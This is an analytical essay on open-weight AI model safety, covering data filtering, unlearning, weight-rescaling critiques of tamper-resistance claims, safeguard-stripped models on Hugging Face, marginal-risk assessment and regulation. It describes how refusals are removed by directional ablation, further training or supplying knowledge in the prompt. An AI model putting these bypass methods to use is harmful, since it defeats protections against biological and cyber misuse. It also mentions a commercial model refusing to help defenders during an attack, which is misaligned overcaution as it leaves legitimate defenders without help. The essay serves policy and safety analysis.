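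The researchers also tried to strengthen the filter by adding false biology to the final phase of pretraining. This slowed the attack slightly on the multiple-choice test, but it often raised the filtered models' scores on other tests. They suspect that even false text about biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. Russinovich later had more success by teaching false answers after pretraining.

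### Information supplied in the prompt

A model can use a fact it never learned if the prompt contains it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when they had the summary. This is a serious gap because many AI systems now search the web and put what they find into the prompt.

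Adding a circuit breaker to the filtered models largely stopped them from using the supplied text, but no version withstood further training combined with a summary in the prompt. A public copy without the circuit breaker would make the circuit breaker pointless, though that copy would still lack the knowledge that was filtered out.

The researchers point out that someone who can find the right passage could read it without a model. This is a fair reply when the passage contains the whole answer, but it is weaker when a model helps by combining many sources or explaining them to a beginner. The test didn't measure either kind of help.

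### Same answers, different speed of learning

In October 2026, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* challenged the main result of Deep Ignorance. It argues that how fast a model learns depends on both the information it already contains and how its weights are represented.

A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose its score for adding a greeting is the product of the two weights. Then 1 and 4, 2 and 2, and 16 and 0.25 all give a score of 4, and a user would see no difference between the three models. Now someone trains each model to greet more. The simplest training rule changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the score, and the effect of changing one weight depends on the size of the other. So in one small step, each weight might grow by a thousandth of the other:

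| Weights before | Score before | Weights after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 4 | 1.004 and 4.001 | 4.017 |
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 2.002 and 2.002 | 4.008 |
| 16 and 0.25 | 4 | 16.00025 and 0.266 | 4.256 |

The second model learns about half as fast as the first, and the third about 15 times as fast. Real language models can also be rescaled without changing their answers. Their attention heads compare tokens by multiplying two sets of weights, so anyone can multiply one set by a number and divide the other by the same number. This takes one pass through those weights and no training.

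The researchers applied this rescaling to the strongly filtered and unfiltered models that O'Brien and colleagues published. They then trained each version on 1,172 WMDP-Bio questions for 293 steps and tested it on another 100. The table gives averages over three runs, except for the steps, which are medians.

| Model | Steps to reach 60% on training questions | Final score on training questions | Final score on new questions |
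|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as published | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered, as published | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn quickly | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

After rescaling, the filtered model learned the training questions as fast as the unfiltered one. Rescaling the unfiltered model the other way made it seem more resistant than the filtered model, although nobody had removed any of its knowledge. The introduction concludes from this that the original resistance results are "simply artifacts of the parameterization chosen to represent the model".

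That conclusion goes too far, because the experiment didn't include an unfiltered model rescaled to learn quickly. An attacker would use whichever version of a model learns fastest, so the fair comparison is between the fastest filtered model and the fastest unfiltered one. On new questions, the rescaled filtered model was still 6 points behind the unfiltered one, though with 100 questions and three runs that gap could be chance.

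The attack was also very different from the original, lasting 293 steps instead of 10,000 and using test questions instead of scientific papers. Those questions included the 405 that models can answer from the options alone, so some of the improvement may be skill at the test rather than knowledge of biology. The researchers also note that their exact mathematical result covers only the simplest training rule, and that other rules need their own analysis.

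The theoretical argument is stronger. A model can quickly learn what a set of documents teaches even if its weights contain no information about those documents. The paper proves this with a very small example. Each input is 1 or −1, and the correct answer is the same number. The model multiplies the input by a weight of 0, so it always answers 0, whatever the correct answer is. One training step changes the weight to 1, which makes every answer correct. The original weight contained no information about the task, but the input already contained everything needed to learn it. Similarly, a filtered model trained on ordinary biology may need little further training to learn dangerous biology.

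So a developer can't guarantee resistance just by showing that the training text was clean. The paper's discussion is more measured than its introduction and describes the result as a limit on guarantees, "not on the usefulness of unlearning or filtering". O'Brien and colleagues are not known to have published a reply. Until someone repeats their long attack on rescaled models, 10,000 steps is best treated as the result of one kind of attack rather than a minimum for any attack.

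### Filtering compared with unlearning

Unlearning has the same weakness as Fool's Gold because it starts with a model that already has the dangerous knowledge. The developer may have published that model as a base model or an earlier checkpoint. For example, the models released with Deep Ignorance include the unfiltered model both with and without a circuit breaker. Even when no earlier version is public, unlearned knowledge is often recoverable, as Zhong and Raghunathan found with Zephyr-RMU.

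Filtering dangerous material out of the training data from the start leaves no version of the model that has the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also published checkpoints from partway through the filtered training, and these give an attacker no easier way to recover what was left out. A developer who filters can therefore publish the base model and every checkpoint for auditors to compare, while one who relies on unlearning or Fool's Gold has a reason to withhold them. But filtering can't be applied to a finished model, so correcting a mistake in the filter may mean pretraining again. The whole set of pretraining runs for O'Brien and colleagues' fairly small models cost up to $476,000.

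Filtering also takes more training to undo, but estimates of how much more vary widely. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as the unwanted subject and models with up to 1.8 billion weights. They measured how much training on medical papers each model needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. At the largest size, a model filtered by whole documents needed 1.5 times as much as one that had been through unlearning. A model whose filter hid individual medical words and phrases, including those in otherwise harmless documents, needed 13 times as much.

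In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) got even lower figures for ordinary filtering. Their filtered model with a billion weights caught up with the unfiltered one after training on about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel. Adding unlearning raised this to 150,000. They then tried using the removed documents as negative examples, periodically adjusting the weights during pretraining to make the model worse at predicting them. This raised the requirement to 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, but still only 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining.

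These figures differ greatly from the 305 million tokens in Deep Ignorance, partly because the studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, probably well before it learns enough facts to answer questions about them. An attacker wants the facts, so the smaller figures may understate the work involved. A month after the October critique, Glarou and Jaggi still describe filtering as much more durable than unlearning, but they don't address the critique in their main text.

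It isn't clear how these findings apply to models with hundreds of billions of weights or more. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering became more effective as models grew. Their largest model with word-level filtering was only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth. But Casper and colleagues point out that larger models may learn more from the few relevant documents a filter misses. They also cite gpt-oss, where filtering seems to have made little difference, and suggest that the details of the filter matter. Developers rarely publish those details, so it is hard to tell why one filter works and another doesn't.

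### What filtering cannot remove

Filtering works best on knowledge that comes from a small share of the training text, such as the properties of a particular virus. It works poorly on general dispositions, such as rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested two small models from another research group, one of them pretrained without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to retrain to comply with harmful requests, and it was much easier to mislead with examples in the prompt. The researchers suggest that complying requires no rare facts, so a model can learn to do it from almost any text.

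A developer who filters dangerous knowledge out of the training data still has to teach the model to refuse, and an attacker can remove those refusals with directional ablation or further training, as with any other model. But a filtered model may then try to answer a dangerous question without knowing the answer.

Rathi and Radford found that a model can learn to refuse medical questions even when medical content has been filtered out of its training data. Some researchers have worried that a model must know about a danger to recognise and refuse it. After the models were trained to refuse medical questions, the one with word-level filtering refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more harmless requests. The model with document filtering did worse and refused harmless requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think their filtered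 models learn to separate familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones. This would explain why filtered models had trouble telling two branches of medicine apart, and it suggests that a developer couldn't easily set different rules for different filtered subjects.

General skills are harder to filter out. Casper and colleagues call it an open question whether filtering can limit hacking, because attacking and defending computer systems are so closely connected. Much of the text that teaches a model to find and fix a flaw also teaches it to exploit one, and removing all of it would make the model a worse programmer. Removing only hacking guides might not help much. In OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss failed at hacking mostly because of general weaknesses, and a developer who fixes those to make the model better at ordinary programming will probably make it better at hacking too.

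Casper and colleagues conclude from the existing studies that filtering out a whole field protects more durably than filtering out a niche topic, perhaps because a model can work out some of what is missing from the surrounding subject. A broader filter leaves the model less to infer from, but it also removes more knowledge that legitimate users could use. In both medical studies, filtering also made the models somewhat worse at biology.

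## What platforms, developers and governments do about open weights

Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so it cannot affect models that are already public. People who want one of those models without its refusals rarely need to edit it themselves, because somebody has usually uploaded an edited copy. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in July the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed.

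That figure is rough, because one edited model can appear several times in different file formats, and the count misses edited models whose uploaders left off the label. The edited models are also a small part of the site. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) put the site's total at more than 200,000 text-generation models a year earlier, so 6,500 would be about 3%. Neither number measures how many people use the edited models or what they use them for.

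### Edited models, free and for sale

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model that no longer refuses anything can help with all three, but its creator may not have designed it for any of them. In early October, the company took down an edited version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI. The uploader had advertised it for offensive cyber operations. The uploader's other edited version stayed on the site, though users must accept conditions before downloading it. The uploader claims it refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests.

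The advertising alone doesn't explain why Hugging Face removed one model and left others. When Stokel-Walker's article came out in November, the site still hosted another version of GLM-5.3 that its creators described as built for offensive cybersecurity and claimed to have tested on writing ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had treated the models differently.

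Removing a model from the main hosting site doesn't remove the copies people already have, but Bengio and colleagues consider removal a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Similarly, Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he distinguished that from giving everyone the modified model.

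Enforcing a stricter policy would be difficult because a site would first have to work out which uploads are edited versions of which models. Casper and colleagues estimate that doing this across Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of pairwise comparisons. They also say that existing methods don't handle models made by averaging the weights of several others. Developers can try to mark their weights so that copies stay recognisable, but ordinary further training or compression can make the marks undetectable. Tse and colleagues note that the original model's licence restrictions often go missing when somebody uploads a modified version.

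Companies have also begun to sell access to edited models. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) describes a startup in Palo Alto, California, that launched an edited version of GLM-5.3 on 31 August, within weeks of the original's release. The startup used a weight edit of the kind that Arditi and colleagues described, and it advertises the model for offensive cyber work that other models refuse. A spokesperson said the model will not produce text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm.

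CTC West Point warned about this kind of service. In one way it is easier to control than a file, because the company has a legal address, knows who its customers are and can cut them off.

The startup promises on its website that the strengths of the "base model" carry over unchanged, but it uses that term for the finished GLM-5.3 assistant. The edited models in both articles were made from tuned models, so their makers didn't need a pretrained base model.

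People who remove safeguards from models argue that most of their users mean no harm. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular program for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". He also says that most demand comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026). That may well be true, since refusals obstruct ordinary security work, but no one has published figures on who the users are. Even if nearly all of them are harmless, a few capable attackers could do a lot of damage.

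### Risk compared with what already exists

An edited model is a serious problem only if it lets people do harm they could not easily do otherwise. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes assessing it in six steps. An assessor names the threat, establishes how serious it is without open models, lists the existing defences, shows what risk open models add, considers how easily society could defend against that added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties.

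Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to research on seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, biological weapons and scams. Most studies had not clearly measured marginal risk. For example, a study might show that a model answers questions about a dangerous pathogen but not check whether a web search would give the same answers. The researchers concluded that the evidence was too weak to say how much risk open models added, not that the models were safe. They also concluded that the answer would change as models improved.

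The marginal risk of open weights has changed in cybersecurity. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues gave automated searches for software flaws as an example of low marginal risk. In September 2026, Anthropic published tests of the open-weight model GLM-5.3, summarised in *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026). GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from the public because it considered it too dangerous, succeeded in 56. In a second test, on open-source software, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2, the previous open version, scored zero. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200.

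The marginal risk of GLM-5.3 depends on which model it is compared with. The right baseline is the best model that attackers could already get, and most could not use Mythos Preview, which its developer had withheld. GLM-5.3 did much better than GLM-5.2 and only slightly worse than Mythos Preview, which is a sign of high marginal risk. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in such findings, but anyone with the hardware can download GLM-5.3 and test it.

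Marginal risk can also understate the total risk when releases follow one another quickly. Suppose that existing tools give an attacker a 10% chance of success and that ten developers each release a model that adds one percentage point. Each developer can truthfully report a marginal risk of one point, yet the attacker's chance has doubled to 20%. OpenAI's staff raised this problem in their worst-case test of gpt-oss, and Bengio and colleagues also raise it. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers regularly review the cumulative trend as well as each release, though a developer has little reason to hold back a model while its competitors keep releasing theirs.

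The same reasoning applies to a base model. If the tuned version is already public, the comparison should include it and measure what the base model adds. When refusals are the only safeguard, the base model adds very little. It adds more when post-training hid knowledge that the base model still has.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the US Commerce Department to report on the benefits and risks of open models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the report in July 2024. It concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights at that time, but it did not rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government collect evidence, watch for signs of danger and prepare to act. President Trump rescinded the executive order in January 2025.

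The NTIA's conclusion was reasonable given the evidence in 2024, but it is a poor guide to 2026 because open models have come much closer to the best closed ones. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open models were 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the gap at less than a year, and by August *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* put it at several months.

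Bengio and colleagues think the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk the decision-makers will accept. They write that developers should not release the weights of more capable models before evaluating the risks, including what an attacker could do by training the model further. They don't recommend a specific policy, and they consider it unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open model for harmful purposes.

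### What developers test and publish

Few developers have reported that kind of evaluation. Casper and colleagues read the technical documents for ten of the most downloaded open model families released between January and October 2025, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 and GLM-4.5. They recorded which safety measures each developer described.

| Measure | Families whose documents mention it |
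|---|---|
| Removing unsafe training data | 6 of 10 |
| Training for tamper resistance | 0 of 10 |
| Testing the model after tampering | 1 of 10 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 of 10 |
| Ways to trace copies | 0 of 10 |

gpt-oss was the one exception on tampering tests. Casper and colleagues did not judge the quality of what developers reported, and they stress that a developer may have taken a measure without reporting it. Some of the data removal took place after pretraining, when it probably does less to prevent tampering. Still, an outsider choosing between these models in late 2025 could find out how nine of them behaved as released, but the developers had not reported how those nine behaved after someone altered them.

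The framework Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 would require much more. One of its two authors, Z.AI, develops GLM-5.3 and has a great deal at stake. The framework covers only open models whose abilities in risky areas approach or match the best available.

Tse and colleagues ask developers to assess the most dangerous version of a model that a skilled and well-funded group could make from the weights, rather than only the model as released. Before release, developers should attack their own model by training it further, editing its weights and altering its activations, and should give auditors full access to the weights and internal states. They also want developers to compare the results with existing tools and closed models. A model needs more testing the closer it comes to the most capable closed models, and one that surpasses them should have an outside audit and continuous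 monitoring after release. Developers should repeat the relevant tests after any important change to the training data, the post-training methods or the form of release.

The results place a model in one of three zones. The developer publishes the weights if the model is in the green zone, releases it in stages or restricts access if it is in the yellow zone, and suspends the release if it is in the red zone. Tse and colleagues argue that the limits should be stricter for open models, because an ability that is tolerable when a company monitors the model's use may not be tolerable when anyone can edit the weights.

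Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then more people got access through Z.AI's servers, and the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This gave defenders some time to prepare but did not keep the model's abilities from attackers, as Anthropic's tests and the startup's edited version show. A staged release is useful if the developer is willing to stop at an early stage when the results are bad, and the framework leaves that decision to the developer. It also recommends an overall judgement of risk instead of a pass mark. This makes sense for such a varied problem, but it makes it hard for outsiders to show that a developer broke its own rules.

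The framework doesn't treat pretrained base models separately. It requires a green-zone release to have acceptable risk for "both the base model and potential post-release modifications", but "base model" there appears to mean the model as released, before outsiders change it. A developer who followed the framework's logic would still have to test a published base model, because a well-funded group could do its own post-training on it.

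### Laws and proposals

The EU's AI Act is the most developed law on the subject, and it partly exempts open models. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Those who publish the weights under a free and open licence don't, though they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, whether or not the weights are open. According to Özcan and colleagues, the voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act puts more emphasis on safeguards and documentation before release because open models are hard to monitor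 afterwards.

Someone who modifies a model can become its legal provider and take on duties of their own. According to Tse and colleagues, this happens when the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a modifier as a provider if the modification uses more than a third as much computing power as the original training.

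Removing refusals takes far less compute than the Commission's threshold. Even Jack Morris's adapter for gpt-oss-20b took under 0.4% of the processor-hours of the original training, and directional ablation requires no training. The Commission's test therefore does not cover the least compute-intensive way of making an open model more dangerous. A regulator could still argue that removing the safeguards changed the model's systemic risk, but would have to explain why the Commission's rule of thumb should not apply.

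The guidelines also treat all the training a developer does after the main pretraining run as part of the same model's life, so a base model and the assistant the same company makes from it count as one model with one set of duties. This prevents a developer from avoiding the rules by relabelling a model after some extra training. It also means that publishing the base version carries no special duty.

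American rules are weaker. In August 2026, the Trump administration introduced a voluntary framework in which the largest US developers give new models to the federal government for a safety check before release. Wright reported that the framework exempts all open-source models, that the administration had not published details of the check, and that no other federal policy requires developers to build in particular safeguards. The exemption therefore covers both open base models and open tuned ones.

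Congress is considering three stronger proposals, none of which had become law by early December 2026: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties.

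The government's power to block a model's release matters most for open weights, because its last real chance to act is before the developer uploads the file. Liability is harder to apply, because a rule about unintended actions might not cover the harm when someone else removes a model's refusals and uses it in an attack. In that case, the model does what the attacker intended.

It is unclear whether any of the three would treat a base model differently from a tuned one. If a regulator tested only the finished assistant, it might approve a release whose base model still had knowledge that post-training had suppressed. Lawmakers could address this by requiring tests of every set of weights that a developer plans to publish, without creating a separate category for base models.

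No American law would have stopped Z.AI from publishing GLM-5.3 in China. China's 2023 rules on generative AI services cover open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues found in 2025 that the rules dealt mainly with content control, intellectual property and user rights. A national standards committee has since recommended that model providers and open-source communities develop shared rules and specify prohibited uses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* calls the risks of open-weight models an "area of mutual interest", because the models cross borders and no single developer can control them.

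### The case for openness and the case for restriction

One of the best arguments for open weights comes from an incident at Hugging Face. In July 2026, a commercial model refused to help the company deal with an attacker, so it used the open model GLM 5.2 instead, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). Defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers, and a closed model's safeguards can't always distinguish between them. Advocates of restriction can reply that developers of closed models could give trusted defenders a version with fewer refusals. That would help large organisations that arrange it in advance, but a small hospital in the middle of an attack may not have time to apply.

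Kapoor and colleagues argue that open weights spread power by letting more people decide what a model may say. The developer of a closed model decides this alone, and more and more people get information and communicate through such models. Open weights also let researchers repeat experiments after a company has retired a model, and let hospitals and banks use AI without sending private data to another company. If many products depend on the same closed model, one flaw can affect all of them at once.

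Open weights don't guarantee these benefits. Kapoor and colleagues accept that some research also needs the training data, which developers of open models often keep private. Tse and colleagues point out that many products can depend on a single open model too, and that its developer can't force users to install a correction.

The main argument for restriction is that a developer can publish a closed model later but can't take back an open one, so waiting preserves both choices while nobody knows how dangerous the model is. Özcan and colleagues add that the lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence of safety, because models are improving quickly and nobody systematically checks whether they have crossed a dangerous threshold. Other serious harm has already happened, and Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic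 child sexual abuse material.

Advocates of openness reply that keeping weights private does not reliably prevent misuse either. People trick closed models into harmful answers, and thieves could steal the weights, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft as of December 2025. Delaying a release also gives researchers and defenders less time with the model. And if one country restricts its developers, users can download a model from another. This last argument is strong against national bans on models that already have foreign equivalents, but weaker for a model that is ahead of every other open one, since withholding that model would delay attackers.

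Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, reportedly doubts that the benefits of models without safeguards outweigh their risks. Andrew Arditi, whose research popularised the weight edit, told Stokel-Walker he felt "a bit torn". He reportedly wants a middle course between models that developers fully control and models with almost no restrictions, and research into customising a model without removing all its safeguards. A security firm might then get a model that discusses software attacks but still refuses to help with biological weapons. Such a model would reduce demand for fully unrestricted copies, which is worth doing even though it would not stop a determined attacker.

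Both sides of the debate over open weights are right, but about different models. The benefits of openness should usually outweigh the risks for a model well below the frontier, because it offers attackers little that they don't already have. There is a very good reason to delay releasing a model that gives the public a new ability to cause large-scale harm, because nobody can undo the release. This is especially true in biology, where a society can't fix its weaknesses as quickly as a software company can.

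### What to do with the base model

A developer who has decided to publish a tuned model must still decide what to do with the base model. Publishing both at once does nothing to prevent misuse, but it has the largest benefits. Other groups can do their own post-training instead of trying to undo somebody else's, so the base model is the best starting point for exercising the choice that Kapoor and colleagues value. A university or small company can compete with the developer's assistant without paying for pretraining. Auditors can compare the two versions, which helped Zhong and Raghunathan find hidden behaviour far more reliably. If refusals are the tuned model's only safeguard, publishing the base model too adds little risk.

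The choice is harder when the safeguard comes from unlearning or from a defence like Fool's Gold. Attackers can then avoid the safeguard by starting from the base model, though they have to do their own post-training. A developer could publish the assistant first and the base model six months or a year later. By then, other open models may have caught up, so the base model would add less risk. The delay would also give the developer time to find out whether the assistant's safeguards hold. If attackers break them in the first week, the developer has little reason to keep withholding the base model.

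Delaying the base model's release would hurt auditors most, because they couldn't compare it with the new assistant in the months when people are deciding whether to adopt the assistant. Rivals would have to start from an older base model, which matters a good deal when open models are only months behind closed ones. Researchers would lose less, since many questions about pretraining don't depend on having the newest model. When the delay ends, the developer has to decide whether to release the base model, and should be willing to extend the delay if it finds the model still dangerous after a year.

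Giving the base model only to vetted researchers would preserve much of the auditing without making the weights public. But Meta tried something similar with its first LLaMA models, which were base models, and by March 2023 people it had never approved were sharing copies. A leak becomes more likely as more people get access, and a single leak would permanently end the protection.

Researchers could instead subtract the weights or compare activations on the developer's own servers and take away only the results. Some more technical ways of sharing a model without releasing all its weights are not ready for large models. One is to run some layers on the user's machine and keep the rest on a server, but Casper and colleagues write that it is not well understood how easily an attacker could reconstruct the layers on the server. Encryption that lets people use a model without seeing its weights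 so far works only for models with tens of millions of weights, while leading open models have hundreds of billions or more.

With any form of vetted access, the developer decides who may check its work. It could favour friendly researchers or turn away those in other countries. Casper and colleagues also report that some large open-weight developers don't reliably protect good-faith testers from legal action. Having an independent body choose the researchers would help with favouritism but not with competition, because rival companies would still get nothing they could build on.

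A developer that withholds the base model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, gives up all these benefits. Withholding it makes the model's tuning harder to analyse and denies attackers an unprotected starting point, but it doesn't stop them from removing the tuned model's refusals. For most releases this is a bad trade for the public, though the developer may like it because it keeps competitors from building on expensive pretraining. A developer that withholds the base model for safety should explain which safeguard in the tuned model would fail if the base model were public. If only the refusals would fail, the tuned model is not safe to publish either.

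Publishing only a filtered base model avoids much of this conflict. No version of the model has the filtered-out knowledge, so the developer can release every version to both auditors and rivals. But the model would be less useful to legitimate users in the filtered field, such as vaccine researchers. Filtering also does little about hacking, the area where open models have recently advanced the most, or about dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. The developer also has to choose filtering before pretraining, months before anyone can test how dangerous the finished model would be.

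A developer might eventually be able to keep dangerous knowledge in a separate part of a model and leave that part out of the public release. Legitimate users who need the knowledge, such as vaccine researchers, could still use the complete model on a server after passing a check, while everyone else downloaded the rest. Tse and colleagues describe early research on training models this way. So far, researchers have shown it to work only in small models.
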